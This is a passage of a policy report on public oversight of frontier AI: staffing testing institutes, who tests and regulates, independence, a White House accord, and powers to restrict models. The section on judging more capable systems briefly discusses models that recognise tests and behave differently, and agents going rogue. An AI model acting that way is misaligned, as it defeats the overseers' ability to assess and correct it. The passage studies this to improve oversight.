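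### Why governments struggle to hire

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, blames the government's shortage of AI experts on low pay, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their shares. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. The institute wants Congress to let agencies each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay scales. It also wants money for the US Tech Force, a programme of 1,000 fellows who serve for one or two years. In the programme's first month, more than 35,000 people expressed interest, though it's unclear how many could test a frontier model.

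Transformer, by contrast, reports that CAISI already has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, but lacks money, authority and a secure legal basis. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. They make up at least a tenth of the staff. Someone with a secure job in industry might reasonably refuse to join such an organisation at any salary the government could offer.

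The British comparison supports Transformer's account. AISI's highest ordinary salary is almost the same as the American ceiling, yet AISI employs more than three times as many people, many of whom turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so AISI's pay is probably more competitive locally than the raw figures suggest. The America First Policy Institute also weakens its own case about hiring rules by noting that agencies can already skip most of the usual steps for technical AI jobs until 2028, and that finding suitable candidates is harder than selecting among them. Both accounts support a larger budget and a statute that protects the centre from changes of government. These would probably help more than higher salaries alone.

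Money also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined AISI. The company's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $965 billion by June 2026, so selling cost him a large gain. Requiring such sales will put off some of the people who know the companies best, but without that requirement, a tester with a stake in a company could lose a lot of money by reporting that its model is unsafe.

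Temporary staff raise the same issue. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technical experts who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Such a reserve could work well for building a benefits website, but using it to test unreleased models would be a mistake, because an OpenAI employee might see Anthropic's next product. Secondments from universities and publicly funded laboratories carry less risk, and American law already lets the government and the home institution share the cost.

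Staff who leave for industry take knowledge of the government's tests with them. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, so an institute should replace some of the questions whenever a tester leaves. Short stays are also inefficient. If a specialist stays for two years and spends the first six months waiting for clearance and learning the work, the government loses a quarter of the time it pays for. It can reduce the loss by starting clearance before the job begins and giving newcomers unclassified work until they are cleared.

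Security clearance requirements also shrink the pool of candidates, because states usually reserve the highest clearances for their own citizens. The America First Policy Institute says that most employees of American AI developers are foreign nationals. A government can still hire foreigners for work that doesn't involve secrets. Xander Davies, who leads a team at Britain's AISI that tries to break models' safeguards, is an American who turned down a technology job in San Francisco.

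### Monitoring that never stops

The results of a single model test may be out of date within months. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions monitor AI capabilities continuously, a practice it calls "capability intelligence". They would track how long systems can work alone, which tools they can use, how well they handle images and sound, how much they gain from extra computing time, and how reliable they are in particular fields. The aim is to notice when a new kind of harm becomes plausible or when officials could delegate a new kind of task to AI.

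Each ministry would also sort its uses of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the work and how easily it could reverse a mistake. Using AI to decide disability benefits, for example, needs much more protection against error than using it to draft press releases. Stricter controls, such as an independent review or a suspension, would start automatically when capabilities or incidents reached set levels. Officials would revisit the arrangement every three or six months, looking at incidents, near-misses, model updates and dependence on suppliers.

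Xavier designed the framework to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but six months is probably too long between reviews. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A new model or a serious incident should also prompt an immediate review. The framework synthesizes earlier work, and Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested it. It also relies on courts, regulators and ministries to do monitoring that most of them lack the staff for. A central team could run the tests once and share the results, and each institution could then judge what they mean for its own work.

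### The missing tests for government work

Developers and institutes test models thoroughly on programming, but hardly anyone publishes tests of them on diplomatic work. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) searched 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly titles and abstracts, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five dealt with real problems, such as the risk that a model recommends escalating a conflict, and seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*.

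The often-quoted share, 0.015%, means little because most AI research has nothing to do with foreign policy. The number of papers is more informative, although it may be too low. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records their search had excluded and found no relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, up to 0.6% of all the excluded records, or about 470, could be relevant. That many misses is unlikely, since a paper about diplomacy would normally use one of the search terms. Governments may also have run classified tests, which the search would have missed.

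A model's skill at foreign policy is hard to test because the possible moves are almost unlimited, states hide what they want, and officials disagree about what counts as success. A peace agreement that looks good when signed may collapse two years later. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing models on small tasks rather than on diplomacy as a whole. For example, a model could review a draft treaty and flag every clause that creates an obligation. Experienced lawyers would prepare the correct list, and testers would compare lawyers alone, the model alone and lawyers using the model. They would also check whether the model cited the right clauses, noted ambiguity and referred difficult points to a human.

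Some critics object that reducing foreign policy to test scores would hide political choices behind numbers. This objection is convincing for a task like choosing between sanctions and negotiation, but much less so for finding obligations in a treaty. Better tests could also improve systems that states use for deception or coercion, so Pozniak and Sania suggest restricting access to the most sensitive tests. A foreign ministry has to do some of the testing itself, because it can't send confidential cables to a developer to check how well a model reads them.

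### What a country with 30 specialists could do

The following budget is illustrative. It assumes that each specialist costs $200,000 a year, including pension and office costs.

| Function | Specialists | Staff cost | Other costs | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring capabilities and advising ministers | 6 | $1.2m | $0.5m | Keep |
| Testing the government's own uses of AI | 9 | $1.8m | $2.0m | Keep |
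| Investigating incidents | 5 | $1.0m | $1.5m | Keep |
| Testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks | 6 | $1.2m | $2.0m | Share with allies |
| Safety research | 2 | $0.4m | $1.0m | Share, through joint grants |
| Specialised tests and extra help in a crisis | 2 | $0.4m | $2.0m | Buy |
| Total | 30 | $6.0m | $9.0m | |

A budget of $15 million is about what CAISSI has this year, including its loan. The America First Policy Institute puts total commitments at $39 million for the Singaporean institute and $36 million for the Canadian one, and either sum would cover this budget for about two and a half years. Salaries matching the $500,000 median at AI companies would use up the whole budget. A small country therefore has to recruit with interesting work, quick decisions and perhaps a route home for citizens who have worked abroad.

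The largest team tests the government's own systems because foreign institutes are unlikely to check whether a chatbot explains this country's pension rules correctly or whether its safeguards work in the national language. Advice to ministers also has to stay in-house, since a contractor may have other clients with a stake in the advice.

Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A team of five that did this would have nobody left to investigate anything, so it would be better for them to work normal hours and take turns carrying an emergency phone. Britain can afford a separate unit. Its October budget included £40 million for one to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

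Sharing makes the most sense for tests of frontier models. Developers are unlikely to give dozens of small countries separate access before a release, and repeating AISI's work would cost far more than reading its results. The six specialists could join a larger institute's tests and contribute expertise it lacks, such as in a language or a local industry. In return, they should ask for the transcripts as well as the conclusions.

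However, an ally can stop sharing. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from AISI, which shows that even a close partner can lose access. The small country should therefore keep enough skill and compute to rerun some tests on models that are already public, including open-weight models on its own machines. If its partner stopped sharing, it would learn about new models later, but it could still test them.

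## Which public bodies test, regulate and coordinate

A team that finds a dangerous capability can do little unless some public body has the power to act on it. Governments have four jobs to assign. Fact-finding means testing models to learn what they can do. Rule-making means writing binding requirements, checking that companies follow them and punishing those that don't. Coordination means getting ministries to share information and stop giving companies contradictory orders. Accident investigation means finding out why something went wrong, so that it is less likely to happen again.

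A country can do one of these jobs well and still fail at another. Australia opened an Office of AI in the prime minister's department on 15 July 2026. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the office's role as coordinating agencies on a new AI standard, including energy, water and copyright rules for large data centres. When OpenAI reported the Medicare breach eight weeks later, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Apparently nobody had connected the Office of AI to the inbox that received the report.

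### Who does what

| | Finding facts | Making and enforcing rules | Coordinating | Investigating accidents | Legal basis and powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI; the NSA for the June order | Commerce Department for exports; states for safety rules | Super Intelligence Force | No dedicated body; the Force is designing a reporting system | Mostly presidential orders and voluntary agreements |
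| United Kingdom | AISI | No AI regulator; existing regulators cover their own sectors | Cabinet Office and a new AI Taskforce | A planned incident unit | Ministerial decision; AISI can't compel access |
| European Union | AI Office, with a scientific panel | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems | AI Board of member states | AI Office and national authorities | AI Act; power to demand documents, test models and impose fines |
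| China | State-backed institutes and laboratories | Cyberspace Administration, often with other ministries | Communist Party commission that the Cyberspace Administration serves | Cyberspace Administration, for network incidents | Binding regulations; security reviews of many public chatbots |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ministries, mainly through guidelines | AI headquarters led by the prime minister | Government may study serious cases | 2025 law; power to advise but no penalties |
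| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Science ministry | Presidential AI committee | Science ministry, for suspected breaches | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; corrective orders and small fines |

The American arrangements are the easiest to reverse, because a new president can revoke an executive order in a day. Several federal agencies also have instructions to remove rules. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

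At the other extreme, China's Cyberspace Administration writes rules, enforces them and serves the party commission that coordinates internet policy. This lets it act quickly, and it has issued separate rules for generative AI, the labelling of AI content, humanlike chatbots and AI agents. But there is no obvious public body outside these two that could tell the country's leaders if the agency had made a mistake.

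AISI now appears to belong to the Cabinet Office, though sources disagree. It used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office and places only the AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created at the same time. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* gives the same account. The Cabinet Office also published the October announcement of AISI's renewed work with its Canadian counterpart, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Some reference works list AISI under the new office, which is easy to confuse with the Cabinet Office because it houses some of the Cabinet Office's core functions.

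The move gives AISI easier access to the prime minister. But the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so it has a new reason to prefer favourable findings about the products officials might use.

### What 24 countries have in place

The broadest comparison comes from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which assesses public evidence from 24 countries against 22 indicators. For each indicator, a country receives one of five grades, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements". There are no overall scores or rankings. Four of the indicators correspond roughly to the four functions:

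| Function | Closest indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Making rules | Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Coordinating | Cross-agency coordination and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Investigating accidents | Incident reporting and sharing of near-misses | 6 of 24 |

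Governments have evidently found it easier to write policies and set up committees than to test models or learn from accidents. A committee needs only a decision and some officials, while a testing team needs rare skills and access to the models. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11, but only five of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI systems, for example through approvals or withdrawals.

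The assessment probably overrates governments' rules. A country can receive the second-highest grade for its laws with a bill before parliament and one investigation of an AI product, and France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU regulations. But the researchers counted an arrangement as missing if they found no public evidence of it, which lowers the grades of secretive governments. The data end on 31 August 2026, so they miss the autumn's changes in Washington and London.

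The assessment's independence is also open to question, because it appeared under the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The published criteria reduce this problem, because anyone can check whether a particular law or reporting channel exists. The finding on accident reporting is also plausible given how haphazardly governments learned of the 2026 incidents.

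### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Developers may tell a tester more if it can't punish them. An engineer who notices something odd in a model can ask AISI for help without risking a fine, and the company's lawyers have less reason to sit in on the call. Testers without enforcement powers can also publish awkward results without defending an enforcement decision in court. But they can't stop a company from releasing a model they have found problems with.

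Whether a friendly tester or a regulator gets more faults fixed depends on how many faults developers disclose and what share of those they fix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers know of 100 serious faults in their models. They tell a friendly tester about 80 but fix only 30% of those, or 24. They tell a regulator about only 50, but it gets 90% of those fixed, or 45. The friendly tester would do better only if developers fixed more than 56% of the faults they told it about. If the tester passed its findings to a separate regulator that had to respond to them, and developers then fixed 70% of the 80, they would fix 56 faults. This arrangement does best only if developers remain nearly as open when they know that a regulator will see the findings.

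AISI's experience partly supports both sides. Without legal powers, it has tested several leading models before release and found weaknesses that developers then acknowledged. But in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's lack of legal powers had not protected its access, since the reported White House request to withhold models had nothing to do with fear of British fines.

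*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six systems of oversight as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six standards taken from political theory. AISI gets its worst rating for its ability to correct or stop an AI system, because it can't require changes or block a release. If a developer refuses to give AISI access, neither of them has to tell Parliament. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews and regulates medical AI devices, gets the highest rating for accountability and correction. It has authorised more than 1,250 such devices and can order recalls.

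The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, because Britain set it up to find facts rather than act on them. The low rating is a criticism of the British government, which has a body to test AI but no regulator to receive the findings. The FDA also has an easier task, because most of the devices it reviews do one narrow thing, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the tester and the regulator separate but connect them by law. The tester would publish its findings unless secrecy was necessary, and the regulator would have to say within a fixed period how it would respond to each one. Developers could still discuss minor faults with the tester in confidence, but the law would list the dangers that the tester must always pass on to the regulator, such as serious help with a biological weapon.

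### Aviation, banks and nuclear power

American aviation already separates investigating accidents from enforcing rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the transport secretary must formally reply within 90 days. Manufacturers take part in investigations because they know the aircraft best, and American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. The board's purpose is to prevent future accidents, so it can ask why a tired mechanic made a mistake without first deciding whether to punish the mechanic.

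Investigations of AI accidents would be harder to start than those of airliner crashes, because an AI accident may go unnoticed. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only by going through billions of old runs. The record of what an AI agent did is also usually on the developer's servers, whereas crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders that the airline doesn't control. A government could require developers to keep tamper-proof logs, much as it requires aircraft to carry recorders. The analogy has a deeper weakness that can't be fixed, because aviation became safe by learning from many crashes, and that method doesn't work for an accident so severe that it must not happen even once.

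Bank supervisors look much more like embedded evaluators. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year, read confidential records and can order changes without publishing what they found. The system suits risks that build up quietly, but knowledge and power don't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the power to act, but they moved too slowly.

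Supervisors can measure a bank's safety margin more easily than an AI model's. Loans, deposits and losses are all measured in money, and centuries of bank failures show roughly how much capital a bank needs. Nobody knows how large a safety margin a model needs before it can run without supervision, or what unit to measure it in. Banks also accept intrusive supervision partly in return for benefits such as deposit insurance and emergency loans. AI developers have no comparable bargain with the state, although access to government contracts or public land for data centres could become one.

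In nuclear licensing, a company has to show that its reactor is safe before switching it on. Putting the burden of proof on the company is the main appeal of this approach for AI, since an outside tester can rarely prove that a model is dangerous in the time available. American nuclear history also offers a lesson about having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics believed it was putting promotion ahead of regulation.

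A review that takes years can be worthwhile for a reactor, which stays in one place and keeps much the same design for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months and change its safeguards within days. The FDA has a partial solution for AI devices. As Rost describes, a manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make and which need a new review. A similar plan could let an AI developer fix bugs freely but require new tests before it gave a model more autonomy. It would not cover unexpected skills, which appear without a planned change.

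### Judging something more capable than yourself

Rost argues that all these systems depend on overseers being able to assess independently what they oversee, a condition that political theory seldom states. Rost begins with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court couldn't check how it worked because its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so the court allowed judges to use it only with written warnings. The secrecy was a legal problem that the law could solve. COMPAS does hardly better than untrained volunteers, and any statistician could assess its method once it was disclosed.

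Disclosure helps less with a frontier model. If the model can recognise a test and behave differently, inspectors may have the weights, the training records and the developer's full cooperation and still draw the wrong conclusion. The problem is worse when the system under review is also part of the review, for example when an agency uses a developer's model to read the transcripts from tests of that model's successor. The paper's title, self-referential opacity, refers to this situation, in which the overseer can't assess a system clearly because it relies partly on that system to do so.

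International nuclear inspections are a popular model for AI treaties. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being able to build a bomb. Rost contends that AI testers have nothing comparable to count, because a model that fails a test may still have the skill being tested.

This is a strong argument about certifying that a model is safe, but it proves less than it may seem to. People often check work they couldn't have done themselves. A mathematician can confirm that a computer has found the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, and a minister can see that a network has stopped working without understanding the attack. Rost also expects the gap in ability to interfere less with correcting or stopping a system than with duties that require following its reasoning. So an overseer with limited understanding should rely more on physical limits, such as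 cutting off a model's access to the internet, and less on approving the model after reading its explanations. Officials still need at least some reliable tests to know when to use those limits.

The evidence for the wider pattern is thin. One person devised the standards and did all the rating. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments perform worst, failing four of the six standards, but they involve both the most capable systems and the weakest rules. Rost acknowledges that either could explain the result. For agencies, the practical lesson is not to rely solely on a company's models to check that company's models, and to have people grade a random sample of the transcripts.

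### Independence from industry and from ministers

An agency that can judge a model also needs to be free to publish its findings. A testing body is independent of industry if it can publish a result that costs a developer money without losing its funding, its access to models or its staff's job prospects. It is independent of ministers if it can publish a result that embarrasses them without its head being dismissed or its budget or remit being cut. Few public bodies would fully meet either standard.

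Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, when officials meet company staff every week and members of the public almost never, depend on the companies for information, and hope to work for one of them later. After a few years, the companies' view of what is reasonable can seem like common sense to them.

When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, it was told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that is hard to reconcile with neutral testing. Oduro (2025), who quotes this instruction in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, also objects that the centre became industry's "primary point of contact", while the old institute was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well. FedScoop's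 *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found less change, because the institute had already been the main contact for industry and its core work continued. The instruction to defend American products abroad matters more than the contact role, because it gives the centre an interest in not finding faults in them. That conflict is similar to the one that led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

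Britain has a milder version of the same problem. No law established AISI, so ministers could change its remit without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025, a minister renamed it and narrowed its focus to security and crime, excluding bias and freedom of speech. The announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy.

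A government's institute shouldn't be completely independent of ministers, because voters can remove ministers but not scientists. An elected government can legitimately decide that its institute should study biological weapons before bias. But ministers shouldn't dictate the institute's findings, or wait to see a result before deciding whether the public may read it.

### The case of CAISSI

CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is currently the hardest case for these distinctions. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of its parent institute was also running the centre, which still had no permanent director. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why it no longer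 published its model assessments.

The report on the new arrangement relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The centre may also have an innocent reason for not publishing results, since a team of 20 to 30 people could easily be spending most of its time on classified tests. But critics fear that the administration will soften results to please the industry, and without published results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

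Supporters of the move reasonably reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Powerful people may never read an excellent report from a small office in the Commerce Department, and other agencies respond faster to the White House. AISI moved closer to the British prime minister in July and received a large budget increase in October, though the two may be unrelated. It has also kept publishing, so an office can publish while working near the head of government, and its location matters less than the terms on which it works.

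CAISSI does badly on those terms. An acting director with another full-time job is less able to refuse to delay a report than a permanent director with a fixed term. An informal reporting line leaves few records, so Congress would have trouble finding out who had asked for what. If the White House wants the centre's advice, it could put the arrangement in writing and state that the centre alone decides what its tests show.

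On 25 June, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise funding through 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte withdrew his amendments on the budget and on the cap for specialist experts because nobody yet knew the right figures.

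A statute would stop a future commerce secretary from abolishing the centre simply by announcing it. It would not guarantee funding, because Congress would still have to vote the money each year. It would protect the centre's findings only if it also set the director's term and required publication. The unanimous vote suggests that having a permanent federal tester is much less controversial than deciding what its findings should lead to.

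### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force now sets the direction of American policy. It is newer than CAISSI and, like CAISSI, has no basis in statute. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Four officials lead the Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the September accord.

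The Force also commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological threats and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the 120 days may end without a new regulator.

The Force is best suited to coordination. Commerce, the NSA, CISA and the Pentagon all deal with the same few companies, and a chair with access to the president can settle disputes between these agencies. But the Force is also designing the incident-reporting system and following up the accord, so it is taking on parts of accident investigation and enforcement without the legal powers for either. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge frames model safety as a matter for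 secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. The appointments support his reading, and none of the commissioned report's topics is plainly about consumers.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

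This structure is sensible and resembles how large companies control their finances, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, countered that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

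On 3 December, officials and company representatives agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring models in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

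The dates make the promises easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors will start a month before the companies must have minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so it can make them easy to meet by setting them low.

At the same meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated "the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but unless the government publishes the technical work behind it, the public has to take the word of an administration that promotes the industry and of companies that belong to it.

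An earlier set of promises suggests how long these may last. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies after the November 2024 election whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to Biden's White House. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company's silence doesn't prove that it abandoned its commitments, but no one could require it to answer.

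### Self-regulation and private auditors

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. One proposal would go further and create a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and runs, with the power to make rules for its members and punish those who break them. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which examines firms, fines them and can expel people from the profession. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the authority's rules and can overturn its decisions.

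Such an organisation could hire people on industry salaries and update its rules in weeks. If it had a basis in law, it might also let developers agree on precautions without breaking competition rules. The obvious danger is capture from the first day, since the members would pay for their own supervisor. The brokers' authority oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can dominate it, but the accord has only six signatories. If a rule needed four votes, any three companies could block it. Developers outside the organisation, such as Chinese companies or start-ups, could also ignore its rules.

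The nuclear industry has the most encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded an institute that sends experienced engineers to inspect one another's plants and gives each plant a confidential rating. The companies took it seriously because an accident at any plant would hurt all of them, poor ratings could raise a plant's insurance costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down. AI developers share the first motive, since a disaster caused by one of them would probably bring restrictions on all. But they lack a regulator with comparable powers, so a similar institute for AI might lack the pressure that made the nuclear one effective.

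Private auditors raise the same question on a smaller scale, because they depend on developers for access and future contracts. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported pollution more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

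A government could copy much of this by collecting a fee from each developer and appointing the auditor itself. Random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model and most have already worked for one of the developers. It is also much harder to judge whether a company's AI agents are under control than to measure smoke from a chimney.

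Rechecking auditors' tests would transfer more easily, and it would give CAISSI a clear purpose. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing has left if companies set up internal checks and hire outside evaluators. One answer is for CAISSI to repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests and publish how often the results agree. That would take far fewer people than testing every model from scratch, and auditors would have less to gain by pleasing their clients if they knew a public body might repeat their work.

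## Powers to restrict or stop AI development

A regulator can act on a tester's report of a dangerous model only if the law gives it a suitable power. The table lists the main powers by how much they restrict developers, from mildest to strongest.

| Power | Legal basis in December 2026 | When it acts | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and, from January, New York's RAISE Act | At release | A dangerous model whose developer meets the conditions |
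| Compulsory review | China's security reviews of many public chatbots; only a bill in the United States | Before release | Internal use |
| Licensing | US export licences for models that officials name; no general licence | Before release or export | Anything outside the licence rules, such as domestic training |
| Withdrawal from the market | Article 93 of the EU AI Act; in effect, US export controls | Usually after release | Published weights, and use in other countries |
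| Limits on training | None in the United States, the EU or Britain | Before the model exists | Existing models and hidden training runs |
| Emergency shutdown | General emergency and criminal laws | During an incident | Copies abroad or in unknown places |

Most conditions on release are duties to publish, such as the safety frameworks and model reports that California and New York require. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act closely followed these state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and would have given large developers 30 days to publish any material change to their frameworks. A developer that truthfully reports a serious danger has met such a condition, so the state needs another power to keep the model off the market.

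### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of 10 November would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a single 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But they could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

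This deadline stops the NSA from blocking a model by never answering, but it also means the law works only if the NSA has enough staff to finish its reviews on time. If eight models arrive in the same two months and the NSA can finish five reviews, developers may release the other three without one. This could happen without anyone cheating, since rivals often release models within weeks of each other. Congress could keep the deadline but let the NSA ask a judge for more time when early tests of a model look alarming.

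The reviews would cover weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that often ignored its operators' instructions might pass if it had no unusual skill in those fields. The bill also does not cover internal use. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lapses if Congress does not pass it before January.

### Licensing by export control

Under a licensing system, a company must wait for government approval, however long that takes. A 2024 US Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

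Officials used export law to impose something close to licensing. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules would otherwise allow. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls directly on model weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would also have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration dropped it days before companies had to comply.

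When Commerce lifted the controls, it announced that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the two models, work with the government on protocols and on releases of future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. This gave the department influence over models that did not yet exist, on terms no legislature had written. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 in the same month but said such a process should not become the long-term default, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

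### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission probably has the strongest written powers over general-purpose models of any Western authority. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, belongs in this category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that favours strong AI rules.

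The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks. If these fail, it can demand information and then access to the model. Its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow it to ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's tests so that the company cannot learn the questions.

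Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its maximum fine the next year would be about $1 billion, which is roughly ten days of its contract with SpaceXAI at the full rate and much less than losing the European market would cost it.

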